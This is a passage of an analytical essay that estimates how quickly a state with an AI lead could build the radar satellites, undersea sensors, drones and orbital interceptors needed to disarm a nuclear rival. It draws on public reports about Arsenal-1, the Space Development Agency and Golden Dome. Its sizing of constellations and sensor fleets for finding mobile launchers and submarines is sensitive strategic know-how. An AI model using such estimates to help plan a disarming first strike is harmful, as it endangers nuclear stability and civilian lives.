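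Pimpale expects large savings there too, because suppliers' prices also pay largely for engineering. A star tracker, the device a satellite uses to work out which way it is pointing, can cost more than $100,000, while its camera sensor, housing and electronics may cost a few thousand. If half of all direct costs fell by nine-tenths in this way, total costs would fall by a factor of 3.5 to 6. That would be an enormous change in military budgets, but well short of a tenfold reduction.

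Mass production reduces the saving further. Pimpale says star trackers are expensive because companies make so few of them that each unit carries a large share of the design and testing costs. A state ordering 100,000 interceptors would spread those costs over many units whether people or AI did the work. Defence contracts offer extra room for savings because contractors pay for security clearances and heavy documentation. Even so, the accounts support a three- to fivefold saving better than a tenfold one.

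Cheaper hardware need not arrive much sooner. Amdahl's law, which comes from computer engineering, gives the overall speed-up when only part of a job gets faster. If a share p of the original time speeds up by a factor s, the whole job speeds up by

1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

| Share of the programme that AI accelerates | Overall speed-up if that share goes 10 times faster | Overall speed-up if that share takes no time at all |
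|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.6 times | 1.7 times |
| 60% | 2.2 times | 2.5 times |
| 75% | 3.1 times | 4 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 10 times |

A five-year interceptor programme might spend two years on design and documentation, then three on testing, tooling and making the first batch. Doing the design and documentation ten times faster would cut the total to 3.2 years, and doing them instantly would cut it only to three. Pimpale accepts that the remaining work limits how much time can be saved, and expects that even infinitely capable AI would eventually stop speeding up research because people could not run the experiments fast enough.

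The share of the work that AI cannot speed up could shrink, because good simulation might replace some tests and engineers could run others side by side. Amdahl's law also describes the wait for the first working batch better than the quantity produced afterward. AI will not make a rocket motor cure faster, but a factory with ten times as many casting pits can cure ten times as many motors at once. The slow steps therefore mostly delay the start of mass production, and a rival has that long to react before output begins to climb.

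### What automated arms factories have delivered

The best-known new arms factory in the United States, Arsenal-1 in Ohio, uses hardly any robots. Its owner, Anduril, makes autonomous weapons and uses the factory to build the Fury, an uncrewed jet meant to fly alongside piloted fighters. When reporters visited in March 2026, about 30 people were preparing to assemble the first aircraft at 22 workstations. An executive told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the line was "definitely automation-free to start" (*Look Inside Anduril’s New Factory as Collaborative Combat Aircraft Production Begins*, 2026).

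For speed, Anduril chose to fit wings using people and movable stands, which can switch to another product, rather than a large robot that would have been hard to change. The company also designed the aircraft to be easy to build, with a business-jet engine and, by its own count, 94% of components available commercially.

Anduril began producing the Fury at its Ohio factory in March, ahead of the July target. The first Ohio-built aircraft left the line on 27 July, 557 days after the company announced the factory, according to Plant Services' *Anduril Industries opens Fury aircraft manufacturing facility in Ohio*. That was four months after production started, according to Stassis (2026), *First Anduril YFQ-44A rolls off production line for US CCA program*. These measured times are short for a new aircraft factory.

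The larger numbers are still plans. Anduril's initial goal is 50 aircraft a year, and it says the line could make 150. WYSU reported in *Anduril celebrates first military drone to come off Pickaway County production line* (2026) that at the end of July the main building was unfinished and the one across the street was a shell. By 19 October the site had more than 300 employees, according to J News Network's *Anduril’s Arsenal-1 workforce in Pickaway County passes 300 employees* (2026). The company's target was 250 by the end of the year, and it promises 4,000 by 2035.

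Heavy automation has gone worse in Mesquite, Texas, where General Dynamics opened a plant in May 2024 to make the metal bodies of 155mm artillery shells. The company promised "high levels of automation" in *General Dynamics Ordnance and Tactical Systems Hosts Opening Ceremony* (2024). Dallas Innovates reported a forecast of about 30,000 shell bodies a month, which would nearly have doubled American output. Two years later, the plant had received close to $500 million from the Army but had produced no shell bodies, according to the Pentagon's inspector general, cited in TWZ's *New $500M Artillery Shell Plant Failed to Produce Any 155mm Parts* (2026). To get production started, the company now plans to spend $200 million of its own money and end its partnership with the Turkish firm Repkon, according to Bloomberg Government's *General Dynamics Will Spend $200 Million to Reboot Ammo Plant* (2026).

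General Dynamics has also opened an automated plant in Camden, Arkansas, that fills shells with explosive and assembles them. ExecutiveGov's *Army, General Dynamics OTS Unveil New 155mm Artillery LAP Facility* gives the plant's expected capacity, not its actual output, as 50,000 shells a month. American Machinist's *Anduril’s Multi-Billion-Dollar Brownfield Plan to Boost Sub Program* (2026) describes a more ambitious project that Anduril announced in October 2026, a $3.7 billion, highly automated operation to make submarine parts. Anduril has not built it yet.

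None of these factories tests the industrial explosion directly, because none has general-purpose robots controlled by highly capable AI. Conventional automation is slow to set up largely because engineers must program every motion in advance, and Binder expects AI to remove that step. As of the end of 2026, the fastest start came from a simple design, commercial parts and manual labor, while a heavily automated line failed for two years to make one of the least complicated munitions in the arsenal. A state that began a buildup today would probably hire people first and add robots later.

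### Tacit knowledge, testing, materials and permits

*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) reviewed nine objections to forecasts of explosive economic growth and judged most of them unlikely to be decisive, but it left physical bottlenecks and regulation among the main open questions. Both matter more for a buildup of two to five years than for an economy's long-run growth.

Factories depend partly on tacit knowledge, which is what experienced workers know but have never written down. Before General Dynamics could fill shells at Camden, the Army gave it the full technical documents for a product it had never made. The work still took many document reviews and in-person visits, according to an Army employee in the U.S. Army's *New production facility opens to streamline Army artillery production*. Forethought answers that AI could learn by watching, since cameras and sensors on workers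 would record what manuals leave out. That seems plausible for jobs people already do. It helps less with an orbital interceptor, which nobody has mass-produced, because engineers would have to learn how to make it by trial and error.

Binder's model mostly leaves out the testing of new weapons. The 2017 tables describe how to make more of what the United States made that year, and Binder assumes no new technology beyond the automation itself. But a disarming force would consist mainly of new products. AI could write the test plans and analyse the results, but someone would still have to carry out the physical tests, such as shaking and freezing satellites and firing interceptors at targets in space.

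There is good reason to think that raw materials would slow growth only slightly. Mining makes up only about 1% of output, so an economy can absorb large increases in mining costs. Allowing for poorer ores of copper, iron and other metals lowers the modelled growth rate from 0.79 to about 0.77 a year. Oil is the exception, because cheap reserves would run out by the time the economy had grown about fourfold. This is one reason to expect a costly move to electricity.

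Specialised parts are a harder problem than ores. In the comments on *The AI Industrial Explosion*, one reader suggested that advanced computer chips could delay everything, because the industry is so complex and its lead times so long. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital the economy needs, and that a larger chip industry could compensate for long lead times. But Binder conceded that one of the model's broad sectors might contain a bottleneck that the model misses. The same could be true of missiles. An average across an entire industry doesn't show that a single Boeing site makes every seeker for the PAC-3 interceptor, or that only a few firms make large rocket motors.

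The later essay in the series has a similar problem with waiting time. It counts how long an item takes to make but not how long buyers wait for it. It counts a power transformer as three months, although customers wait years. Leaving out the wait is reasonable over a decade, because new factories would clear the backlog. But a state in the first year of a buildup would still have to join the queue or take other buyers' places in it.

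Delays from permits and construction matter more as everything else speeds up. If a simple economy grows at rate r when new capital works immediately, a delay of τ years lowers its growth rate to g, where g = r × e^(−gτ). With r at 1 per year, the economy doubles in about 8 months without a delay and 12 months with a half-year delay. Making the machines twice as productive would cut the doubling time from 8 months to 4 without the delay, but only from 12 to 7 with it.

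Binder's fastest estimates assume that permits and administration take no time and that robot crews match the fastest construction times ever achieved. Tesla, for instance, built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, while most factories take one to two years. A government in an arms race could waive its own permits, so assuming no permit delays is more realistic for a military buildup than for ordinary business. According to the summary of an interview with Binder in Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth?*, output would double roughly every year even under heavy regulation.

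Binder's broader reply to such objections is that slow adoption would at worst delay an industrial explosion, and that a few more years is "a rounding error" when nobody knows whether sufficiently capable AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. That is fair if the question is whether the explosion will happen, but a rival trying to protect its nuclear forces also needs to know when the delay would occur. A delay before the attacker decided to build would not lengthen the buildup, whereas a few years lost to failed tests and unfinished factories after that decision could give the rival enough time to protect its forces.

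## Time needed to deploy surveillance satellites and undersea sensors

An attacker can't use most of what it builds until it can find its targets, so the buildup takes at least as long as deploying the sensors. On land, the sensors must locate mobile launchers often enough that none can drive out of reach between observations. At sea, they must find every submarine on patrol and track it until the strike.

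### Sizing a radar constellation

A satellite in low orbit can watch one place for only about ten minutes before it moves out of view, according to GAO's *Missile Warning Satellites* (2026), a report by the US Congress's auditors. A launcher driving at 36 kilometres an hour gets 6 kilometres away in ten minutes and 18 in half an hour. If it can drive in any direction, the area it might be in grows with the square of the time, from about 110 square kilometres after ten minutes to about 1,000 after half an hour.

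The number of satellites needed depends mainly on the revisit time, which is the gap between looks at the same place, and the swath width, which is the width of the strip of ground a radar can cover as it passes. As a rough average over the whole globe,

number of satellites = Earth's surface area ÷ (swath width × ground speed × revisit time)

The Earth's surface is 510 million square kilometres, and a satellite in low orbit passes over the ground at about 7 kilometres a second. One satellite observing a strip 1,000 kilometres wide would need about 20 hours to sweep an area equal to the whole surface. Covering the surface once every ten minutes would therefore take about 120 satellites, and covering it once a minute would take about 1,200.

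The Space Development Agency, a Pentagon agency building a large constellation to track missiles, fits 21 satellites on a rocket, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Space Development Agency Faces Challenges Scaling its Growing Constellation*. It planned about one launch a month, according to Defense Daily's *Space Development Agency Expects To Resume Tranche 1 Launches In Early 2026*. At that rate, launching 120 satellites would take six months and launching 1,200 would take almost five years. With weekly launches, 1,200 would take just over a year. If each satellite lasts five years, monthly launches can sustain at most about 1,260. Radar satellites may be heavier, in which case fewer would fit on each rocket.

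The farther each radar can look to either side, the fewer satellites are needed. The Congressional Budget Office's *Alternatives for Military Space Radar* (2007) compared several possible designs for Space Radar, a system the US military planned in the 2000s but dropped before building any satellites. On the most favourable assumptions, nine satellites could see a given place 17–30% of the time. At that rate, keeping one satellite in view at all times would take 30 to 53 satellites, if they were perfectly spaced. MacDonald's *Hide and Seek* (2021), an MIT thesis that simulated attacks on mobile launchers, gives a similar figure of 50 or more, at a total cost of a few hundred billion dollars. If AI cut that cost by a factor of three to five, the total would be something like $50–100 billion, which a superpower could afford over several years.

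Following one truck is harder than detecting that trucks are moving. The radar can easily mistake other traffic for a launcher, so CBO estimated that it might have to check on a single launcher every ten seconds. At that rate, even a satellite with the larger of the study's two antennas could watch only about 11,000 square kilometres. Following launchers across 100,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of South Korea, would take nine such satellites overhead at once. Each would have the area in view only about 2–4% of the time, so the attacker would need some 250 to 450 in orbit. The lower estimates are therefore best read as the minimum for a small search area.

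Better software could replace some of this hardware. CBO calculated that nine satellites would take an average of 151 minutes to spot a vehicle moving at 18 kilometres an hour in North Korea under cautious assumptions about signal processing, but only eight minutes if processing were close to the theoretical best. AI might well close most of that gap, but little further improvement in processing would then be possible.

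An attacker can also lose track of a mobile launcher when it stops. One radar mode detects only moving targets and another has a narrow field of view, according to a proposal published as the Stanton Foundation's *2021 Nuclear Security Grant Proposal Example*. If the launcher parks among other vehicles, the first mode no longer detects it, and the attacker has to find it again with the second.

MacDonald concluded that cheap countermeasures would defeat such a constellation. In *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, Li also doubted that Space Radar could follow China's launchers if their crews took fairly simple precautions. Li still did not consider the launchers safe, because the United States could use so many warheads against them. The Cipher Brief argues, by contrast, that combining radar with optical images erodes the protection of mobile missiles, because camouflage then has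 to fool several kinds of sensor at once. That does make hiding harder, but cloud and darkness still block optical sensors.

### From first contract to working service

The United States has usually taken much longer to field military satellites than it would take just to launch them. The Pentagon began developing the Space Based Infrared System, which detects missiles by their heat, in the mid-1990s and launched the first satellite in 2011, according to GAO.

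The Space Development Agency, founded in 2019, set out to be much faster. It orders a new batch of satellites every two years, adapts commercial designs, and accepts that each satellite will last only about five years. It plans a constellation of at least 300 to 500. Its dates have slipped all the same:

| Milestone | Planned | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Combined test of the demonstration satellites | Late 2022 | First launch in April 2023; by July 2024 the agency had replaced the test with smaller ones |
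| First launch of operational satellites | September 2024 | September 2025 |
| First launch of operational tracking satellites | April 2025 | Not yet launched in March 2026 |
| First launch of the last batch needed for full service | 2029 | – |

Launching took the least time. The agency put 42 data-relay satellites into orbit with two rockets about a month apart. Before that, late parts had delayed the satellites by about a year. One supplier had to redesign and retest a component that several contractors needed, and two of those contractors switched to another supplier.

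Software also caused problems. Raytheon asked to be released from an order for seven satellites after discovering how much extra code the satellites would need, for example to keep working when they lost contact with the ground. The company building the ground system fell so far behind that it doubted it could catch up. Engineers also took longer than expected to calibrate the demonstration satellites in orbit.

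In March 2026 the Space Development Agency paused launches to fix faults in the 42 satellites it already had in orbit, according to Breaking Defense's *SDA hopes to bring satellite laser links into use within next 6 months* (2026). The whole system depends on the satellites passing data to each other by laser, and the agency was at least three months late in showing that they could. A government in a hurry could avoid some of the other delays. SatNews' *Space Development Agency Faces “Growing Pains” as PWSA Scaling Hits Chokepoints* (2026) lists a 45-day government shutdown among the causes, along with supply shortages that appeared when the agency moved from demonstrations to mass production.

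Starlink, SpaceX's internet constellation, is the best evidence that satellite production can be very fast once a design works. SpaceX announced the project in January 2015 and launched the first batch of 60 satellites in May 2019. By May 2024, it had more than 5,000 in orbit. At that average pace, deploying the 1,200 radar satellites in the example above would take a little over a year. But SpaceX took more than four years to launch its first batch, and radar satellites that must distinguish a truck from the ground around it have a harder job than Starlink satellites, which only relay data.

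The National Reconnaissance Office, which runs America's spy satellites, has also moved to a large constellation of small satellites. It launched the first batch in May 2024 and several more that year. Their ability to track moving vehicles is secret, so the launch dates alone do not show how long the office took to get a working service.

China has expanded its reconnaissance fleet in smaller steps. By early 2024 it had launched 15 groups of three Yaogan satellites, according to SpaceNews, as well as what may be the first radar satellite in geosynchronous orbit, which keeps it over roughly the same part of the Earth. China's two largest broadband constellations began launching only in 2024, so it had much less practice than SpaceX at making satellites by the thousand.

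China's high-orbit radar satellite may be a good way to watch aircraft carriers, but it does not remove the need for hundreds of low satellites, because watching missile launchers from that height would take a very different radar. Chen, writing in the South China Morning Post, reported that the satellite had followed a moving oil tanker from 35,800 kilometres up, and that three such satellites could cover the whole globe. But the tanker was about 340 metres long, many times the length of a missile truck. The power or antenna area needed to search a given area also rises with the square of the distance, so a radar at 35,800 kilometres needs nearly 1,300 times as much as one at 1,000 kilometres.

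AI could shorten much of the work that delayed the Space Development Agency. It could write flight software, sort real vehicles from false signals, and test how the parts of the system fit together. The agency's ground contractor alone holds 22 working groups a week to keep companies' systems compatible. AI would have a harder time speeding up parts deliveries, physical testing and calibration in orbit.

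A state that already makes radar satellites could plausibly have a working constellation of about a hundred three to five years after deciding to build one. This estimate allows two or three years to design and fly the first satellites, up to a year to launch the rest, and the remaining time to make them work together. Adapting commercial radar satellites, if the state could do so, might take less time and would also make its purpose less obvious.

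### Why a search at sea takes months

In *Undersea nuclear forces* (2025), the naval analyst Tom Stefanick calculates how long ten nuclear-powered attack submarines would take to search 3 million square kilometres of sea for five missile submarines. That is roughly the area that either Russia's or China's missile submarines probably patrol. In his example, each attack submarine hears anything within 10 kilometres and moves at 10 kilometres an hour, so it sweeps 200 square kilometres an hour. With two attack submarines assigned to each missile submarine, a complete search would take 63 days if the targets stayed still.

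Moving submarines can wander into water that the hunters have already searched. The chance of having found a given one after t days is then

P = 1 − e^(−t ÷ 63)

This reaches 95% after about six months, but if the five searches are independent, the chance of having found all five by then is only 77%. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 290 days. Finishing in a week would take roughly 400 attack submarines, and the US Navy had 50 in late 2022. The example also favors the attacker because it assumes no decoys, false alarms or resistance.

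After finding a submarine, an attacker might have uncrewed vehicles take turns following it. Because the attacker wouldn't know where the submarine was going, a replacement would have to be waiting wherever a vehicle ran low on energy. Stefanick assumes that the vehicles can signal each other from 10 kilometres away. Covering 10 million square kilometres at that spacing would require about 100,000 vehicles in position, plus many more in transit or under repair.

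The number of vehicles depends more on how far they can communicate without being detected than on how far they can travel. Doubling the communication range to 20 kilometres would cut the number to 25,000, while halving it to 5 kilometres would raise the number to 400,000. Even 10 kilometres is optimistic, because the submarine could probably hear a signal loud enough to carry that far. American submarines have tens of millions of square kilometres to hide in, so an attacker would need several times as many vehicles to hunt them.

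Power also limits how long uncrewed vehicles can operate. Chinese naval researchers calculated that a large one with an improved energy supply could travel 2,780 kilometres at 9.3 kilometres an hour, or 560 kilometres at 19. It could therefore run for about 12 days at the lower speed or 30 hours at the higher one, whereas a missile submarine can stay out for months. Diesel engines would extend the range, but they are noisy. Small nuclear reactors would also extend it, but Stefanick expects that making them quiet enough would raise the cost of each vehicle close to that of a crewed submarine.

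Ships might be able to place devices in the open ocean fairly quickly if factories could supply them. A ship moving at 20 kilometres an hour and dropping one every 10 kilometres could place 48 a day, so 20 ships could place 100,000 in about 15 weeks. If each device lasted a year, about six ships could keep replacing them, ignoring trips back to port, but if each lasted a month, it would take about 70 ships working without a break. Better batteries could therefore save the attacker more time than faster laying.

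### Cables on the seabed

Seabed cables solve much of the problem of powering undersea sensors and getting their data ashore. The closest precedent is SOSUS, the US Navy's network of underwater microphones. The navy installed the first full-size array off the Bahamas in 1952 and opened the first regular listening stations in 1954. It then spent decades extending the network, which helped American submarines trail Soviet ones in secret. The quick start depended on friendly coastlines and on Soviet submarines that were much noisier than today's.

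The detection range of such arrays varies widely. In a Chinese navy study that Stefanick cites, the range at which a SOSUS array in the Miyako Strait, between two Japanese islands, would detect a slow submarine was between 5 and 63 kilometres, depending on conditions and on how analysts processed the sound. The strait is 250 kilometres wide, so two arrays would just about cover it at the longest range, but it would take 25 at the shortest.

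In early 2010 China finished a fibre-optic listening array on the seabed, connected to the shore. In 2017 state media announced a plan to spend more than 2 billion yuan (about $300 million) over five years on an underwater surveillance network in the South and East China Seas. Graham and Singer, in *China's burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent*, describe a broader project, with five layers of sensors from the seabed to space, that was still under construction in 2025. It is part of what Horowitz (2026), in *China's Undersea Strategy*, calls arguably the most consequential undersea expansion since the Cold War. Russia has been installing seabed sonar in the Arctic, some of it up to 160 kilometres from the coast, and is developing an uncrewed vehicle that can imitate a submarine.

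These projects took years even in waters close to home. An attacker would have to lay sensors in a rival's patrol areas, where the rival could use aircraft, ships, mines and its own sensors to stop the work or destroy the sensors already laid. AI could choose better sites and help design the equipment, but ships would still have to travel to those sites.

The equipment would also need testing in different seasons. In the deep central part of the South China Sea, background noise can differ by a factor of 100 between winter and summer. Near Hainan, a small change in direction can change how much sound is lost in transit by a factor of 100 to 1,000. A network that worked well in January might miss submarines in July, and the attacker would have to either wait to find out or trust a simulation. AI could improve the simulation, but an attacker planning to catch every submarine at once would have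 good reason to want a real test.

### Could satellites see submarines instead?

Satellites would not need undersea cables or batteries, or have to be placed in defended waters. Their radar can sometimes detect a submarine's surface wake, which is strongest when the submarine is moving fast at shallow depth and weaker in high winds. Missile submarines on patrol usually move slowly and deep, and Stefanick found no evidence that satellites could reliably track them by their wakes.

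Laser light can reach some way below the sea surface. Stefanick estimates that a satellite would need to fire about 2,000 pulses a second to hit a submarine 10 metres wide with three of them as the satellite passed over. Given the energy each pulse needs, that would take roughly 2 kilowatts, which is demanding but possible. But this covers only a single line across the sea. Searching a strip 10 kilometres wide, with lines 100 metres apart, would take 100 times as much power, or about 200 kilowatts. Laser light also cannot reliably get through cloud, which covers the Taiwan Strait between half and nearly 80% of the time. An attacker relying on the laser satellites that Pimpale suggests would need clear skies over all the patrol areas at the same time.

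### Whether submarines can stay hidden for decades

Stefanick expects missile submarines to remain reliable for 20 years and beyond, partly because computers can extract only so much from noisy data. A system sensitive enough to catch very faint signals will also produce many false alarms, and the tracking software may link these into tracks of submarines that do not exist. Above a certain density of false alarms, tracking can fail however much computing power is available. Sanchez reached a similar conclusion in *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”* after reviewing quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI. Sanchez found a real but incremental improvement only in AI processing of passive sonar, which listens without sending out sound.

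Stefanick also argues that the same technology helps defenders sooner. Near its own coast, a country can easily recharge vehicles and repair sensors, and it can use active sonar, which sends out loud pulses, without worrying about being heard. While an intruder searches for a missile submarine, the defender searches for the intruder. If these are independent random searches with detection rates a for the defender and b for the intruder, the chance that the defender succeeds first is a ÷ (a + b). A defender with three times the intruder's detection rate would succeed first 75% of the time. Adding sensors improves the defender's odds further.

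The arguments against Stefanick are mostly about numbers and speed. Asia Times raises the possibility of undersea drones numerous enough to overwhelm defences, and the Center for Maritime Strategy's *Unmanned Vessels Threaten to Undermine the Sea-Based Deterrent* warns that uncrewed vessels could make missile submarines vulnerable. Neither possibility removes the communication problem. But Stefanick calls a force of 100,000 vehicles impractical largely because of the cost of building and maintaining it, and an industrial explosion could change that.

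Stefanick also expects sensors to improve at about the same pace in the United States, China and Russia. That is reasonable for ordinary military competition, but it leaves out the case where one state has far better AI than the others. A large enough lead could let an attacker improve its sensors faster than the defender could improve its protection. Winter-Levy, who draws on Stefanick's work, told 80,000 Hours that temporary windows of vulnerability at sea were possible, though an attacker would still need to be confident of finding every submarine.

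In peacetime, when few submarines are at sea, an attacker might avoid having to search the ocean by waiting outside port and following each submarine from the start of its patrol. Stefanick accepts that this would remove the hardest part of the problem. But defenders can sweep the waters behind a departing submarine for anything following it. This takes much less effort than searching a whole ocean, because defenders know exactly where their own submarine is.

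## Time needed to build uncrewed fleets, strike weapons and missile defences

Once sensors find a target, the attacker has to track or destroy it, and then intercept any surviving missiles that are launched. The United States has recently tried to build early versions of the hardware for each of these jobs, in far smaller numbers than a disarming attack would need, and most of these programs have run late.

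### Drones, a robot submarine and a hypersonic missile

In August 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a programme to field several thousand cheap autonomous drones within 18 to 24 months. After two years, press reports put the number delivered in the hundreds. The Pentagon passed the work to a new office, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, and started a separate programme that aimed to buy hundreds of thousands of small attack drones by 2027. These small drones are simple weapons, like those Ukraine already makes in bulk, and would be little use against a silo or a submarine.

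Orca, an uncrewed submarine about as long as two buses, is closer to what an attacker would need at sea. Boeing was due to deliver the first of five to the US Navy in December 2020, but the first test vehicle arrived in December 2023. GAO reported in 2022 that the programme was at least three years late and 64% over its original cost, and that the Navy had never required Boeing to show it was ready to manufacture the design. Stefanick's example of a fleet able to track missile submarines had 100,000 vehicles, 20,000 times the Orca order.

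The US Army planned to field Dark Eagle, a conventional missile that flies at more than five times the speed of sound, by September 2023. The Army called off tests that year because of launcher faults, and first fired the missile successfully from its own launcher in December 2024.

Strike weapons are the part of the buildup least likely to delay an attacker, because it could use the nuclear missiles it already has. Pimpale wants more accurate missiles mainly to reduce the death toll. A missile that lands within 50 metres of a silo can destroy it with a 5-kiloton warhead, and one that lands within 10 to 15 metres needs only 0.3 kilotons. Most of the improvement would come from signal processing and software, which AI could help develop faster. Greater accuracy might make leaders more willing to order an attack, but a state that didn't care about the death toll could do without it.

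### Golden Dome after almost two years

President Trump ordered Golden Dome in January 2025. In May he put the cost at $175 billion, including systems to be fielded "in less than three years", according to TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost*. The Pentagon now aims to have a first working version by summer 2028 and the finished system in 2035, DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026) reported in November.

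The interceptors in orbit will come later than 2028. The Space Force has given 12 companies a total of $3.2 billion to develop prototypes. Jamison (2026), in *Space Force Plans 2027 Flight Demonstrations for Golden Dome's Orbital Interceptors*, gives the schedule, and Edwards (2026), in *Gen. Guetlein*, reports how far the companies had got:

| Step | Planned date | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
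| First of four development milestones | – | All 12 companies had passed by August |
| Prototype interceptors fly | From 2027 | Not yet due |
| An interceptor finds and destroys a missile in flight | 2029 | Not yet due |
| The government starts buying them | From 2030 | Not yet due |

So if the schedule holds, procurement will start five years after the president's order. Any system that works in 2028 will have to rely mostly on existing weapons, linked by new software and sensors.

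Golden Dome testing has so far focused on software. The first two large tests, including one at White Sands, New Mexico, in June 2026, checked whether the command system could pass data from sensors to weapons in new ways, according to DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026). In July, the Pentagon ordered 36 more missile-tracking satellites for up to $1.75 billion, according to Dinner's *Space Force orders 36 more Golden Dome missile-tracking satellites, for $1.75 billion* (2026).

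Getting the parts to work together is already proving hard. Some important Space Force satellites can't communicate with each other, and the fix may cost about $1 billion, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Taps Viasat for $450 Million Golden Dome Data Relay Operations Center* (2026), which summarised reporting by Breaking Defense. The Space Force is considering 12 or 13 extra satellites to translate between a network built by SpaceX and the others.

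Estimates of Golden Dome's cost vary widely. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, says $185 billion. The Congressional Budget Office estimated $1.2 trillion over 20 years for a system that would do what the president's order describes. Todd Harrison of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, has put the range at $250 billion to $2.4 trillion, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says*. Guetlein told lawmakers that outside estimators simply multiply the cost of old systems, as NPR's *Trump's proposed 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026) reported. But he has told them that if interceptors able to hit a missile just after launch prove unaffordable, "we will not go into production", according to Defense One (2026).

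Politics could delay the programme or end it. A former Pentagon official quoted by Waterman (2026), in *Former DoD Official Warns Golden Dome May Not Outlive Trump Presidency*, doubts that it will survive a change of president. A lack of money did not delay it in 2026. Congress had provided nearly $25 billion, and by November the programme had committed all of it to contracts. The 2027–2030 test schedule therefore reflects engineering limits more than budget limits.

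### How many interceptors it takes to stop one missile

The best time to hit a missile is during its first few minutes of flight, while its engines are burning, because it is bright and slow and hasn't yet released its warheads or decoys. But the interceptor has to be close by at launch. An interceptor on a satellite in low orbit circles the Earth about every hour and a half, so it is out of reach of any particular launch site nearly all the time.

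Lair, Lewis and Stein (2026), in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, work out how many satellites this takes. In simplified form, their model is

interceptors in orbit = missiles × area the orbits cover ÷ area one interceptor can reach

The number of orbiting interceptors a missile shield needs depends heavily on how long the missile's engines burn. A fast North Korean missile, which the country may not yet be able to build, could burn for 100 seconds. If the shield needs 30 seconds to detect the launch and release an interceptor, the interceptor has 70 seconds to reach the missile before its engines stop. At 4 kilometres a second, it can travel 280 kilometres in that time, so it can protect a circle of about 250,000 square kilometres. The Earth's surface is equal in area to nearly 2,100 such circles. Because North Korea lies south of 43 degrees north, the interceptors can stay between 43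 degrees north and south, which leaves out about a third of the globe. The shield therefore needs about 1,400 interceptors in orbit to have one in range of a single missile.

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* gives a similar figure, more than 1,600 for a single North Korean Hwasong-18. But the number per missile varies enormously with the missile:

| Estimate | Missiles launched together | Interceptors in orbit | Per missile |
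|---|---|---|---|
| Lair and colleagues, Russian Sarmat, 245-second burn | 34 | 2,646 | about 80 |
| Lair and colleagues, Chinese silo field, 190-second burn | 110 | 27,319 | about 250 |
| Congressional Budget Office, two shots at each missile | 10 | 7,800 | 780 |
| Lair and colleagues, fast North Korean missile, 100-second burn | 4 | 5,646 | about 1,400 |
| Pimpale | 10 | 100,000 | 10,000 |

The Sarmat figure is low partly because it is based on the shield having another 100 seconds to intercept the missile after its engines stop. By then the missile may have released some of its warheads.

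Faster interceptors would reach further, but they need much more fuel. In the North Korean example, doubling the speed to 8 kilometres a second cuts the number needed from 5,646 to 1,413, but each satellite then weighs 5.4 tonnes instead of 0.7, so the total weight to launch nearly doubles. A quicker decision also reduces the number needed, without making each satellite heavier. Allowing 15 seconds for detection and release instead of 30 cuts the original 5,646 to 3,830, though Lair and colleagues point out that this leaves people no time to decide and that the system might shoot at a peaceful rocket. AI could plausibly help here, since the work is mostly sensing and classification. Even if it cut the time to zero, stopping the 100-second missile would still take about 690 interceptors.

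A disarming attacker would worry most about a submarine it had missed. Because the submarine could be anywhere, the satellites would have to cover the whole globe. If it fired 16 missiles with a 190-second burn, the same model gives about 6,400 interceptors, or 12,700 with two shots at each missile. With a 100-second burn, two shots would take about 66,000. Somewhat fewer might be enough, because submarines fire roughly one missile a minute and the satellites move more than 400 kilometres in that time, bringing fresh interceptors into range between launches. But the model also assumes that interceptors reach full speed instantly, which makes the numbers too low.

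Pimpale's figure of 100,000 interceptors is therefore a high estimate. It assumes a salvo of ten missiles and 10,000 interceptors for each, which is far too many for most missiles. The attacker might get by with a much smaller constellation, which strengthens the case for a fast buildup.

### What Pimpale's two to five years assumes

Pimpale estimates that a state could break out two to five years after gaining a sufficient lead in AI, and that building the missile defences would take three to five years. Pimpale considers missile defence essential to the scheme, so two years is too short and the consistent range is three to five years.

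The shield would have two main layers. The orbital layer would have about 100,000 interceptors and cost around $20 billion, half for the interceptors and half for launching them. The ground layer would have hundreds of missiles, each carrying tens of small vehicles that steer into warheads. Pimpale thinks it highly likely that this layer could stop 20 missiles with 16 warheads each. Lasers would help it tell warheads from decoys by using a pulse of light to boil off a thin layer of an object's surface, which pushes a light decoy off course but hardly moves a heavy warhead.

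The ground layer would depend on those lasers. A recent American Physical Society study concluded that within 15 years, the current US system for hitting warheads in space would reliably stop at most the simplest attacks, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Golden Dome A Scientific Assessment*. The system is vulnerable to countermeasures such as decoys.

Pimpale's shield only has to stop a few dozen missiles that survive the first strike, rather than a full arsenal. This task is much easier than the one given to Golden Dome.

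Pimpale's price for the orbital layer is much harder to defend than its size. Pimpale assumes $100,000 per interceptor, while the Congressional Budget Office assumes an average of $22 million, including launch. If AI cut the CBO's figure tenfold, 100,000 interceptors would still cost $220 billion, eleven times Pimpale's total. Pimpale starts from the estimated price of Brilliant Pebbles, a cancelled American design from the 1980s, which was about $1 million each in today's money. But Pimpale's interceptor weighs about a tonne, whereas a Brilliant Pebble was supposed to weigh about 45 kilograms, plus a housing of up to the same weight. Most of the tonne is propellant, which is cheap, but the heavier interceptor also needs larger tanks and engines.

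A superpower could find $220 billion over four or five years, so the higher price doesn't rule out the plan, but it does cast doubt on the timetable. Expensive hardware usually costs so much because it takes many hours of skilled work and parts that few companies make, and both also slow production.

The next assumption is that everything can be launched. At a tonne each, 100,000 interceptors would need about 5,700 flights of SpaceX's Falcon 9, or roughly 35 years at the 2025 rate of about 165 a year. Pimpale expects Starship, SpaceX's much larger rocket, to be reusable and cheap by then. If it carried 100 tonnes at a time, it could launch them all in 1,000 flights, nearly one a day for three years. The smaller constellation of 12,700 looks much easier to launch. At the 0.7 tonnes that Lair and colleagues calculate for their slowest interceptor, it would need about 520 Falcon 9 flights, which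 SpaceX could complete in a little over three years if it launched nothing else.

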